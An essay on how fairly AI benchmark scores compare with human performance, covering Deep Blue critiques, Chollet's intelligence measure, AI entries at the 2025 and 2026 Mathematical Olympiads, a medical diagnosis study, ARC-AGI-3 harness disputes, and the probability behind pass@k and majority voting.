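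Critics already complained about brute force when Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match, in 1996. In Time's *Can Machines Think?*, an organiser of humans-only tournaments remarked that nobody invites forklifts to weightlifting competitions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told The Spokesman-Review that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it did not. He said deep thinking could be bypassed in chess, as one can fly without flapping wings. Even IBM's Murray Campbell, quoted in Humanist's *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, said there was "no psychology at work" in the machine. Kasparov later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way an alarm clock is, though losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better.

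These critics made different complaints. The forklift remark is about what a contest is for, as in Suits's account of games. Hofstadter's is about chess, which turned out to be a worse test of thought than he had supposed. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* called it absurd to credit Deep Blue with a mind, because it wanted and feared nothing. That objection would apply equally to a machine that examined three moves a minute. Kasparov also complained that humans had intervened in the machine during the 1997 match, as the Los Angeles Times recalled in *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* If he was right, even someone who cared only about results would have reason to object, since the result would not have been the machine's own.

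The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied to the brute-force complaint within days of the match. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the long version of his New York Times article, McDermott (1997) says that Deep Blue is not intelligent, or only "a little bit". But he thinks this is because it is so narrow, not because it uses brute force. It can't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it has just won.

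He thinks the critics wrongly assume that intelligent behaviour must come from intelligent steps. Any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into smaller operations that aren't intelligent, and those operations will look as blind as Deep Blue's. Each neuron in a grandmaster's brain is blind in the same way. We also can't find out how grandmasters think by asking them. Suppose much of a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others she has studied. She would be unaware of the comparisons, so the right move would seem to "just occur" to her, and we would call it insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, we would see them all and call the process laborious.

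This is a good argument against treating blind steps as proof that a machine lacks intelligence. It doesn't show that blind steps add up to intelligence in any given case, and McDermott doesn't claim that it does. It is also compatible with Block's argument. The moves Deep Blue took from a database of grandmasters' openings from the previous hundred years were echoes in Block's sense, but no one had written down the moves it found by search.

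McDermott ends with the same image as Hofstadter but uses it to reach the opposite conclusion. He writes that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. A contributor to the Humanist discussion made the same point about the Wright brothers. Everyone agrees that flying means staying up in the air, however one does it. But Turing and Block disagree about whether thinking is also defined by its result, so only people who already side with Turing will find the comparison persuasive.

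John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, criticized computer chess for a different reason. Researchers used to call chess the fruit fly of AI because it was convenient for experiments. McCarthy complained, in a passage quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* (2010), that competition and commerce had taken over, as if geneticists after 1910 had bred fruit flies for racing. He accepted the machine's victory as genuine but argued that such a win can teach scientists little about intelligence.

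### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), describes how Deep Blue dismayed many computer-chess researchers. They had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and a simpler approach based on massive search beat them. They objected that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy, and that it was not how people played chess.

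Sutton thinks they were wrong about the strategy. The biggest lesson he draws from seventy years of AI research is that general methods that use growing computing power win in the end, by a large margin. Building in human knowledge tends to hurt performance in the long run, because it complicates a program in ways that make it less able to use extra computing power.

Sutton's essay is about which methods work. It doesn't show that search is thinking, or that a contest between a searching machine and a person is fair. But it weakens one version of the brute-force complaint, which treats an inhuman method as a sign that success will not last. If Sutton's history is right, that has been a bad way to predict which machines would succeed. Sutton also cares about process. He wants agents that can discover things as we do, and thinks that building in our existing discoveries makes it harder to see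 how discovery works. Block's machine, which contains only what its programmers had already thought of, would be about as far from such an agent as possible.

### Competence, performance and two kinds of bias

Psychologists describe the gap between a score and an ability more precisely by distinguishing performance from competence. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by copying from her neighbour, or perform badly despite her competence because she panics in the exam.

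Critics of AI scores usually have in mind a student who copies answers. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair", a standard familiar from research on animals. As Ying and colleagues summarise his argument, differences in how people and machines take a test can hide what each is able to do.

Research on dogs shows why the standard is necessary. In one test of whether animals can track hidden objects, the experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the animal the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that they could not track hidden objects. But the dogs were distracted by the container and followed it instead of the reward. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz,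 2025) reports that several other tests now suggest dogs can track hidden objects.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar mistake with language models. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given none of these. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

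Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the underlying error, which is to assume that a model lacks a competence because it failed a test, when something incidental may have caused the failure. One possible cause is too little computation. A model may fail when it has to answer immediately but succeed when it can write out a long chain of intermediate steps, just as a student may fail to solve a problem in her head but solve it with pen and paper. A tester who limits a model's computation to make a contest look fair may therefore fail to detect a competence the model has.

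This defends large budgets only up to a point. A long chain of reasoning resembles a student's rough work, but extra tries also help someone with no competence. Anyone can open a three-digit combination lock with enough guesses. Improvement with more computing power therefore doesn't by itself show that a system had the ability all along.

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that if a model matches people but uses a different strategy, its solution must lack generality. This bears on the first step of the objection to AI scores, which holds that a score shows a capability only if the entrant used the means the test presupposes. Suppose a model learns a procedure for addition that works for any two numbers but isn't the one children learn at school. It would be strange to say that it can't add. But Millière and Rathkopf would deny that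 a model can add if it has only memorised a table of sums, because the table is useless for a sum it doesn't contain.

They anticipate the reply that human thought must be the standard because it is the only undisputed example we have. They agree that research has to start there, but they treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for. This leaves open whether a machine must work the same way to qualify.

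This reply defeats the first step when "means" refers to a machine's inner workings, but not when it refers to conditions such as the number of attempts. A weaker version of the first step could still hold, namely that a score shows a capability only if the method behind it would also work on other problems of the same kind.

### Chollet on buying skill

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, builds a theory around that kind of generality, defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two people learn Swedish to the same standard, one in six months and the other in six years, they are equally skilled, but the faster learner has shown more intelligence by Chollet's definition.

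On this view, a score on a single task reveals little, because developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can raise it as high as they like. The high score then hides how badly the system copes with anything new. Block's machine is the extreme case, since it has every answer built in and cannot learn.

Chollet uses this to explain why, as the writer Pamela McCorduck complained, critics said a computer wasn't thinking whenever it learned to do something clever. He believes the critics often had a point, because the same win can be evidence of different things, as with the Go champion and the Go program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn, while the intelligence behind a chess program may be that of the researchers who wrote it.

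A fair comparison, by his account, has to allow for four things:

- **Priors:** what each side knew before it began to learn.
- **Experience:** how much practice each side has had.
- **Scope:** how wide a range of tasks the comparison covers.
- **Generalisation difficulty:** how far the tasks differ from anything either side has practised.

He designed ARC, a set of puzzles that later led to ARC-AGI-3, to meet these conditions. The puzzles rely on an explicit list of priors, which he chose to match the knowledge people are born with as closely as possible.

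Chollet discusses computing power separately from the four. Riehl objects to what happens during the test, whereas Chollet is mainly concerned with what happened before it. A system that searched for hours but had never practised anything similar might do well by his definition, while one that answered at the first attempt after training on millions of similar puzzles might do badly.

The conditions are hard to apply because it is unclear how a model's training text compares with a human childhood, and outsiders often don't know what a company's model was trained on. Chollet also doesn't want the conditions applied everywhere. He considers skill at a task a perfectly appropriate measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system, but it isn't enough when the system has to handle situations its makers did not plan for.

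### What the process predicts

That exception gives even someone who cares only about results a reason to ask how a machine works. Imagine two programs that add whole numbers from 0 to 99. One stores all 10,000 possible sums in a table, and the other adds digit by digit and carries. Both score 100% on a test of 500 such sums. The scores give a buyer no reason to prefer either program, but a buyer who looks at how they work will know that the first can't add 100 and 7, because that sum isn't in its table.

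More testing would also have exposed the table, if the tests had included a three-digit number. Knowledge of the process is most valuable where nobody has run the right test, or where nobody can because the tasks that matter haven't come up yet. Block's conversation machine would also fail outside the cases it was built for. If the programmers prepared an hour of conversation, it could not reply in the sixty-first minute. Block points out that people have limits too, since no one could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. That protects his argument about the definition of intelligence, but a user would still want to know whether the machine could continue past the first hour.

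Clever Hans, a horse famous in the 1900s for doing arithmetic, was responding to cues that his owner gave without realising it. He answered correctly only when someone was there to give him the cues. Voudouris and colleagues compare him with image-recognition models that sometimes outdid people at naming common objects. The models' accuracy collapsed when researchers altered the pictures in ways no human observer could see, because the models had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture. Their original scores were accurate but did not reveal this reliance.

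Looking inside a system can also show that it is better than its score. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments by Neel Nanda and colleagues with a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised answers and then developed a general procedure. For a while the memorised answers interfered with the procedure and held down the network's score on new sums, so the score understated what the network had learned.

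A humanlike process is not necessarily safer. Deep Blue's search was nothing like a grandmaster's conscious thinking, yet it worked on chess positions that nobody had seen before. It was also useless for anything except chess. A buyer needs to know how far beyond the tested tasks a process will work. If the highway authority plans to use the same system for its next fifty bridges, including some with designs no one has built before, it should find out how the system got the first one right.

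## Matching the test conditions

Burnell and colleagues reasonably ask that people and machines take a test under the same conditions, but the tester has to decide which conditions count. She can leave the machine with an advantage that no human contestant had, such as a search engine in a closed-book exam. She can also handicap the machine by taking away something every human contestant had, while believing she is making the test fair. Confiscating the only calculator in an exam room removes an advantage, but confiscating the only pair of glasses handicaps the student who needs them, because the others can already see the paper.

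### The 2025 Olympiad

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems at the 2025 Olympiad, earning 35 of 42 points. Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that the company had tested its model "under the same rules as human contestants": two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, the official problem statements, and proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medallists recruited by OpenAI marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores.

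Google DeepMind's entry also worked in ordinary language, from the official problems and within the students' time limit. The year before, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for the company's systems, which then took two to three days and scored 28 points. But *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes some help that a student would not get in the exam hall. The newer system could explore several possible solutions at once and combine them before answering. The company had given it access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and its instructions contained general hints about how to approach Olympiad questions.

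The objection to the solutions and hints is fairly weak, because students also prepare with past problems and advice from coaches, although they can't take their notes into the exam. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that the AI's preparation was far less specialised than that of human competitors. The parallel exploration is harder to excuse, because no student can do it.

### Tao's seven changes to the exam

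Tao responded to the excitement with three posts on the social network Mastodon, which he said were not aimed at any particular result. He objected to the idea that a task is either within AI's reach or beyond it. He wrote that a tool's capability varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help it gets, and on how people report the results.

He then imagined an Olympiad team leader changing the format of the exam in seven ways. The table compares six of these changes with what the two companies said about their entries.

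| Change to the students' exam | OpenAI's account | Google DeepMind's account |
|---|---|---|
| Several days for each question | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| The leader rewrites the questions to make them easier to work with | Official problem statements | Official problem statements |
| Calculators, textbooks, proof software or the internet | No tools or internet | Access to a collection of solutions |
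| All six students work on one problem and share their progress | Not mentioned | Explored and combined several solutions at once |
| The leader suggests approaches and steers students away from dead ends | Not mentioned | General hints in the instructions |
| The leader submits only the best of the students' solutions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, apart from combining solutions |

Tao wrote that students who might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of these formats. In every case the students would still have written the proofs.

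Wei didn't say in his announcement how many copies of the model ran, how many proofs it wrote for each problem or how it chose between them. The phrase "the same rules as human contestants" therefore may not rule out conferring and picking the best solution, though the students aren't allowed to do either. Riehl wrote that AI models "often" choose the best of several attempts, but only OpenAI could say whether its entry did.

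Both companies could keep to the official time limit without limiting how much thinking their systems did. Tao imagined the leader putting his students in a machine that speeds up time, so that months or years pass for them during one exam session. Running copies of a system in parallel has a similar effect. A hundred copies running for four and a half hours do 450 hours of thinking between them, more than eleven forty-hour weeks.

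In Tao's seventh change, the leader silently withdraws the team if no student finds a satisfactory solution. A company that tests its model in private can do the same. OpenAI took no part in the official process for AI companies, so it could have kept a poor score private. According to its researcher Noam Brown, the Olympiad had invited the company to enter a version that used formal proofs, and OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, by one of the people who mark the papers, points out that students, by contrast, have their marks published even when they score zero on a problem.

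For these reasons Tao wanted a test method that the competing teams had not chosen, and refused to comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition. Disclosing the method in advance stops a company from trying several set-ups and describing only the one that worked. If the company also has to announce that it is entering, it cannot hide a failure.

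### How much the organisers checked

The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's score and called its solutions "astonishing in many respects". But in a statement quoted in The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025), he said the organisation could not validate any company's methods, or confirm whether people had been involved or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Luong and Lockhart include a similar caution in a note at the end of their announcement.

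Some graders doubted that the AI solutions had been "officially" graded. Marking students' papers involves confidential marking schemes, arguments from team leaders and discussion among coordinators to keep the marks consistent. According to the coordinator, representatives of AI companies walked around the 2025 closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Another grader, in *IMO 2025* (2025), calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and says that an arbiter outside the AI companies should set and publish the conditions.

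The proofs seem to have been sound. Dolinar's graders found Google DeepMind's clear and mostly easy to follow. One reader of the coordinator's post checked three of OpenAI's and thought they would all have earned full marks, though one was repetitive for long stretches. The doubts about grading therefore matter less than the doubts about method, because anyone can check whether a finished proof is correct, but nobody can tell from it how many failed attempts came before.

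### A single model without tools

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they mainly affect comparisons between AI models. It says both entries were general-purpose language models without outside tools, so the mathematics had to come from the models. It also answers Tao with his own example, arguing that 99.99% of high-school students would still almost always score zero if they had all his changes except proof software, internet searches and hints that practically give away the first mark.

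That is probably right, so the systems probably didn't get their scores just by guessing many times. But Tao compared bronze medallists with gold medallists, while the reply compares ordinary students with both. A system could be far better than almost every teenager and still have reached a gold-medal score only with help that would lift a bronze medallist to the same score. The word "single" doesn't settle this either, since the owner of one model can run as many copies of it as they can pay for.

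Results from that summer support Tao, because the same model could appear very weak or worthy of a gold medal depending on who ran it. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on competition problems, gave the Olympiad paper to several models that were already on sale, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Riehl reported in Scientific American that none of them produced a completely correct solution. Other researchers then got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems by adding extra steps and, on some problems, a hint. According to commenters on the coordinator's post, the hints were to use induction on the first problem and analytic geometry on the second.

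Other entrants made some of Tao's changes openly. The start-up Harmonic published machine-checked proofs of five problems, and ByteDance solved four. People had to reword the questions for these systems, which needed days to answer them.

The 2025 exam also made 35 points easier to reach than usual. An Olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. Only 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on it, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and only 55 others got any marks. The AI systems solved every other problem and scored 35, exactly the gold-medal threshold. On an exam with the normal mix, the same systems might have missed gold.

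The 2025 results are good evidence that AI systems could write correct proofs of easy and medium Olympiad problems within the students' time limit. They are much weaker evidence that a system limited to as much thinking as one student can do would have won a medal, because neither company published the information needed to check that.

### Full marks in 2026

A year later, at the Olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores. Huawei entered its Celia system, and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) entered its dots-note-3.0 model. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. The threshold for gold was 29 points, so the claimed scores were well above it this time, and the difficulty of one problem could no longer explain the result.

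The conditions were stricter too, at least as Xiaohongshu described them. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had a set time to submit solutions to the organisers for marking. The rules banned all human intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that this covered giving hints, editing answers and choosing between several solutions the system produced.

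These rules would prevent most of what Tao imagined a team leader doing. But they apply to people, and a system could write a thousand proofs, have a second model mark them and submit the one with the highest mark without human help. Neither company published how many attempts its system made or how much computing power it used, so the 2026 rules don't answer Riehl's objection.

Full marks also make it impossible to tell who was better. Asharq Al-Awsat notes that the systems did not beat all the humans, because seven students got the same score. A harder exam might have separated them, with either the systems or the students ahead.

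Outsiders may eventually be able to check one of the results. Xiaohongshu says it will release dots-note-3.0 openly, and *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the lightest of the company's three new models. If people can run it on ordinary budgets and get similar proofs on new problems, it will be much harder to suspect a huge hidden effort. Deedy Das, an investor, says he gave the 2026 questions to four other leading models and all of them scored 42, but his test was informal and the problems were public by then.

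Other contests have come closer to what Tao asked for. Under the IOAI (2026) rules for the AI track of the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, the jury's ranking shows which entries' output processes the jury verified. Companies can disclose the details in confidence, which removes one reason to withhold them. A model that the public can't use receives a percentile score but no award, and the organisers make any comparison with the human contestants.

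First Proof, a test based on research problems, goes further. Nature reports that ten researchers each supplied a question they had solved but not yet published, so no model could have found the answer online. In a trial round in February 2026, teams used whatever AI systems they liked, and the organisers couldn't check whether people had helped. For the second round, the organisers ran the models themselves and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers. When the organiser runs the test, readers don't have to rely on a company's account of hints or human choices, and a company can't quietly withdraw after a bad result.

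### Doctors without a search engine

Critics in the Olympiad disputes worry that the machine had too much help, but in a well-known medical comparison by Microsoft, the humans had too little. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The diagnostician, either a person or an AI system, starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for.

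Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator is a harness in which one model plays a panel of doctors. Some propose diagnoses or choose tests, while others challenge the panel's reasoning or track the cost. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, the system diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one practising physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20%.

Both sides received the same opening description and could ask for the same information, but the physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. Microsoft said it wanted a fair comparison with raw human performance. Banning search engines also helped prevent solution contamination, because the journal had published the cases and a doctor might have found the answer by typing in the symptoms.

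Even so, besides preventing cheating, the ban stopped doctors from looking things up and asking colleagues, as they normally would with a puzzling patient. The model had no search engine during the test either, but its training had already exposed it to an enormous amount of medical writing. Microsoft's conditions were reasonably equal for comparing what each side can do from memory, but they put the doctors at a disadvantage if the aim was to find out whether the system would do better than a doctor at work.

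An earlier study gives some idea of how much the ban lowered the physicians' scores. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians cases from the same journal and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. Their lists included the right one 33.6% of the time when they worked unaided and 44.4% when they could use search and other standard resources. A Google language model working alone reached 59.1%. If search had helped Microsoft's physicians by a similar amount, most of the 60-percentage-point gap would have remained. The comparison is rough, because McDuff's clinicians read the whole case at once and had ten guesses.

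The objection to teams has little force here. Without the simulated panel, o3 correctly diagnosed 78.6% of the cases, so the panel added very little to its accuracy. The panel mainly helped by ordering cheaper tests. A more elaborate version, configured to maximize accuracy, reached 85.5%.

So Microsoft's result supports only the claim that the system is much better than unaided general physicians at diagnosing hard cases from a medical journal. It doesn't show that the system would beat the same physicians in a clinic, where they have their usual resources and most patients have common conditions.

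Korom and colleagues (2025) later studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an assistant built on an OpenAI model checked some clinicians' decisions as they worked. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without the assistant. The trial didn't compare clinicians with AI working alone, but it is more useful than Microsoft's contest for a clinic deciding whether to buy such a tool, because everyone in it worked under normal conditions.

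### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with humans. OpenAI complained that the testers had handicapped the AI system.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test, which puzzled its makers because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. In its test attempts, they saw it spend a long time on every move without making progress. The official harness kept the model's past moves and some brief notes but deleted the reasoning behind them, and it dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

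Sol was like a detective who wakes up every morning with a list of the people she has interviewed but no memory of whom she suspects. She can reconstruct her theory from the list, but she has to do it again each day, and after a few weeks the list's first pages go missing.

When OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction, which summarises long histories instead of cutting them off, the score on the public games nearly tripled and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that this test was fairer because it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its own products.

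ARC Prize has since tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. It calls the plain version, in which the model keeps only its own notes, the Standard harness, and the version with retained reasoning and compaction the Provider Adapter harness. The two famous figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from about 36 percentage points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort:

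| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score depends heavily on how much it reasons in the Standard harness, but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter harness. This is probably because, without its memory, the model has to spend much of its effort working out again what it had already understood. That explanation fits OpenAI's finding that Sol thought for less time before each move once it could remember its earlier thoughts, but it doesn't explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

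ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so a difference in scores can't come from features that one company built for its own product. ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, by deciding for itself what is worth writing down.

The second argument is weaker. A model deserves credit for keeping good notes, but the people who set the human baseline didn't need that skill, because they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Some people with severe amnesia are highly intelligent and would still do badly in a game they had to work out afresh every turn. A low score in the Standard harness may therefore mean that a model can't solve the puzzles, or only that it can't solve them while forgetting its own thoughts. Only the second test can show which.

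ARC Prize's argument about comparing models is better, although identical treatment doesn't guarantee equal conditions. OpenAI trained its models to rely on private reasoning that stays available, so they lose much more in the Standard harness than a model trained to write everything in visible notes would. But OpenAI has an interest in a test that uses its own settings, and if every company chose the settings that suited its model best, nobody could tell how much of a high score came from the model.

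Restoring the model's memory removes a handicap. It could in principle also give the model an advantage over people, since software can preserve its reasoning more exactly than anyone remembers theirs, but contests allow people that kind of advantage too. Letting the model write and run programs, however, gives it an advantage over the human testers. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra built its own maze solvers and planning software for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers couldn't run code and didn't even have a scratch pad.

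The Provider Adapter score is therefore the fairer one to use in a comparison with people. It supports the claim that Astra, run the way OpenAI intends, can learn unfamiliar puzzle games and play them efficiently. At the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Standard score compares how well models from different companies perform when they have to manage their own notes. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled. The lower Standard score is relevant to a business whose own software discards a model's reasoning between requests, because it is closer to the performance its customers will get from Astra.

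## Repeated attempts, voting and selection

Neither of the companies that announced gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad published how many proofs its system wrote for each problem. Probability theory can't supply that number, but it shows how much extra attempts can help, and that they help only if a person or a program picks out the right one.

### How quickly attempts add up

Suppose a system has a probability p of solving a certain problem in one attempt, and p is 0.2. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, which is 0.8. If a second attempt is independent of the first, so that failing once makes failing again neither more nor less likely, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

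pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system fails on four out of five attempts at a problem, the probability that it writes at least one correct solution in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89.

The same arithmetic applies to people. If six students work separately and each has a 0.2 chance of solving a problem, the probability that at least one of them solves it is 0.74. The advantage is far greater over an exam of five such problems. One student would solve all five about once in 3,000 exams, while six who pooled their papers would have a correct solution to every problem in more than one exam out of five. So the advantage Riehl described is very large, at least for entrants who usually fail alone.

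Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Suppose a system solved a problem on two of ten attempts and the tester wants pass@5. Putting 2/10 into the formula gives 0.67, but estimates made this way are too low on average. Pass@k rises more slowly as p increases, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

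McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use a better estimator, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues. The tester works out how often five attempts drawn at random from the ten would include a success. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them contain only failures. If c of n attempts succeeded, and C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimate is

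1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In this example, the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Any five of ten independent attempts are also five independent attempts, so the estimate is correct on average, though a single estimate from ten attempts can still be far off.

The formula for pass@k applies to a single problem, and people make a mistake when they apply it to the average score on a benchmark. Suppose a system has p = 0.4 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Its average is still 0.2, but ten attempts solve only about 50% of the problems. That includes nearly all of the first half, and more attempts would not solve any of the rest.

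A benchmark average of 20% is compatible with any pass@10 from 20% to 89%. It is 20% if the system always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the others, and 89% if it has the same chance on every problem. Finding out how much more attempts would raise a score requires running the system repeatedly on each problem.

### Voting

A system that can't check its attempts can still choose among them by majority vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His theorem covers a question with two possible answers and an odd number of voters, each of whom is independently right with probability p.

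Take three voters with p = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, because any one of the three might be the voter who is wrong. Adding these gives the majority a 0.648 chance of being right, slightly better than one voter's. For n voters, the calculation adds up every outcome in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), for every j greater than n/2

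Majority voting makes a group more reliable than its members when each member is usually right, and less reliable when each is usually wrong. If voters are independent and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority of 11 voters is right with probability 0.75, and the majority of 101 with probability about 0.98. If each voter's chance is 0.4, those probabilities fall to 0.25 and about 0.02.

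Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win a vote without appearing in most of the attempts. It only has to be more common than any other answer. If the right answer to a sum turns up in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer turns up in more than 5%, the right one will nearly always win. But if one tempting mistake turns up in 50% of attempts, that mistake will win.

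This is why voting can help a model that is wrong most of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, had models answer each question 40 times and took the most common answer. On a set of school maths problems, this raised the score of the smaller of two Llama 2 models from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that the larger model scored with a single answer. Voting helped much less on a test of following chess positions, where the larger model's score rose only from 12% to 13%.

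Condorcet's result also depends on the voters making their mistakes independently. Imagine that on half the questions, all 11 voters take their answer from the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, and on the other half they think for themselves. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 68% of the time instead of 75%. Adding voters can't raise it above 80%, because on half the questions they all repeat the newspaper's mistakes.

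Copies of one model have the same training, and their answers differ only by chance. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much voting helped a Llama 3.1 model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. One attempt scored 64.3%. Voting raised this to 68.7%, and the improvement levelled off at about ten attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 64.3% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote of 11 would have scored about 84%.

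The model seems to have been reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others. Wunderlich and colleagues ran it 20 times on each question. On the questions it answered correctly in less than a quarter of attempts, its accuracy was 8.4%. Voting and three other techniques, which used 15 to 20 times as much computing power, raised that to only 17.4% on average.

Copies of a model mostly have the same gaps, which weakens the comparison with a team of students. Six students with different teachers and favourite topics will cover for one another's gaps, so six copies should gain less from pooling their work than six equally able people would.

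### Who picks the answer

If the system from the earlier example, which has a 0.2 chance of solving a problem, makes ten attempts and submits one at random, its chance of being right is still 0.2. If someone who always recognises a correct solution chooses the attempt, the chance rises to 0.89, so the whole improvement comes from the selection. In general, the success rate of best-of-n is pass@n multiplied by the probability that the selection step picks a correct attempt when there is one.

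Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct, although someone must still recognise the correct one. This means guessing can score absurdly well. A person who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a pass@10 of 99.9% without knowing any of the answers. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from one of their benchmarks because a model allowed to keep answering could guess until it was right.

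An imperfect selection step can still be useful, but small faults matter when correct attempts are rare. Suppose a system solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and its verifier passes every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. A thousand attempts will produce about ten correct solutions and about fifty wrong ones that pass. If the system submits one of these at random, it will be right about one time in six, and making a million attempts wouldn't improve those odds.

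It also matters whether the system checks its own answers or someone else checks them. Suppose an examiner with an answer key lets a student hand in solution after solution, and tells her each time whether she is right. When she succeeds, the examiner has done part of the work by identifying the correct solution, which the student may not have been able to do herself. If another student writes ten solutions, reads them through and hands in a correct one, he has shown that he can recognise a correct solution as well as write one.

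Only the second student's method would work on an unsolved problem, because no examiner has the answer. A system's own choice among its attempts is therefore part of its capability, but help from a grader who knows the answer is not. A score that relies on such a grader shows that the system can produce a correct answer in at least one of its attempts. This may be useful to know, but a customer who receives all the attempts still has to find the correct one.

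A proof checker is separate from the model, but it is part of the system rather than an outside grader. It can test a proof of a new theorem without a known proof to compare it with, and the system's users can run it as often as they like. Software tests can be either part of the system or an outside grader. A programmer may write her own tests before she has a working program, but a benchmark's hidden tests usually come from people who already had a solution.

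Sometimes it is clear without a grader whether an attempt has succeeded. An attacker, for example, can see at once whether she has broken into a computer, so pass@k is a reasonable measure of the danger she poses.

Models are not always good at judging their own work. Wunderlich and colleagues also tested a method in which a model criticises its answer and revises it. The method consistently scored lower than a single attempt, despite using more computing power.

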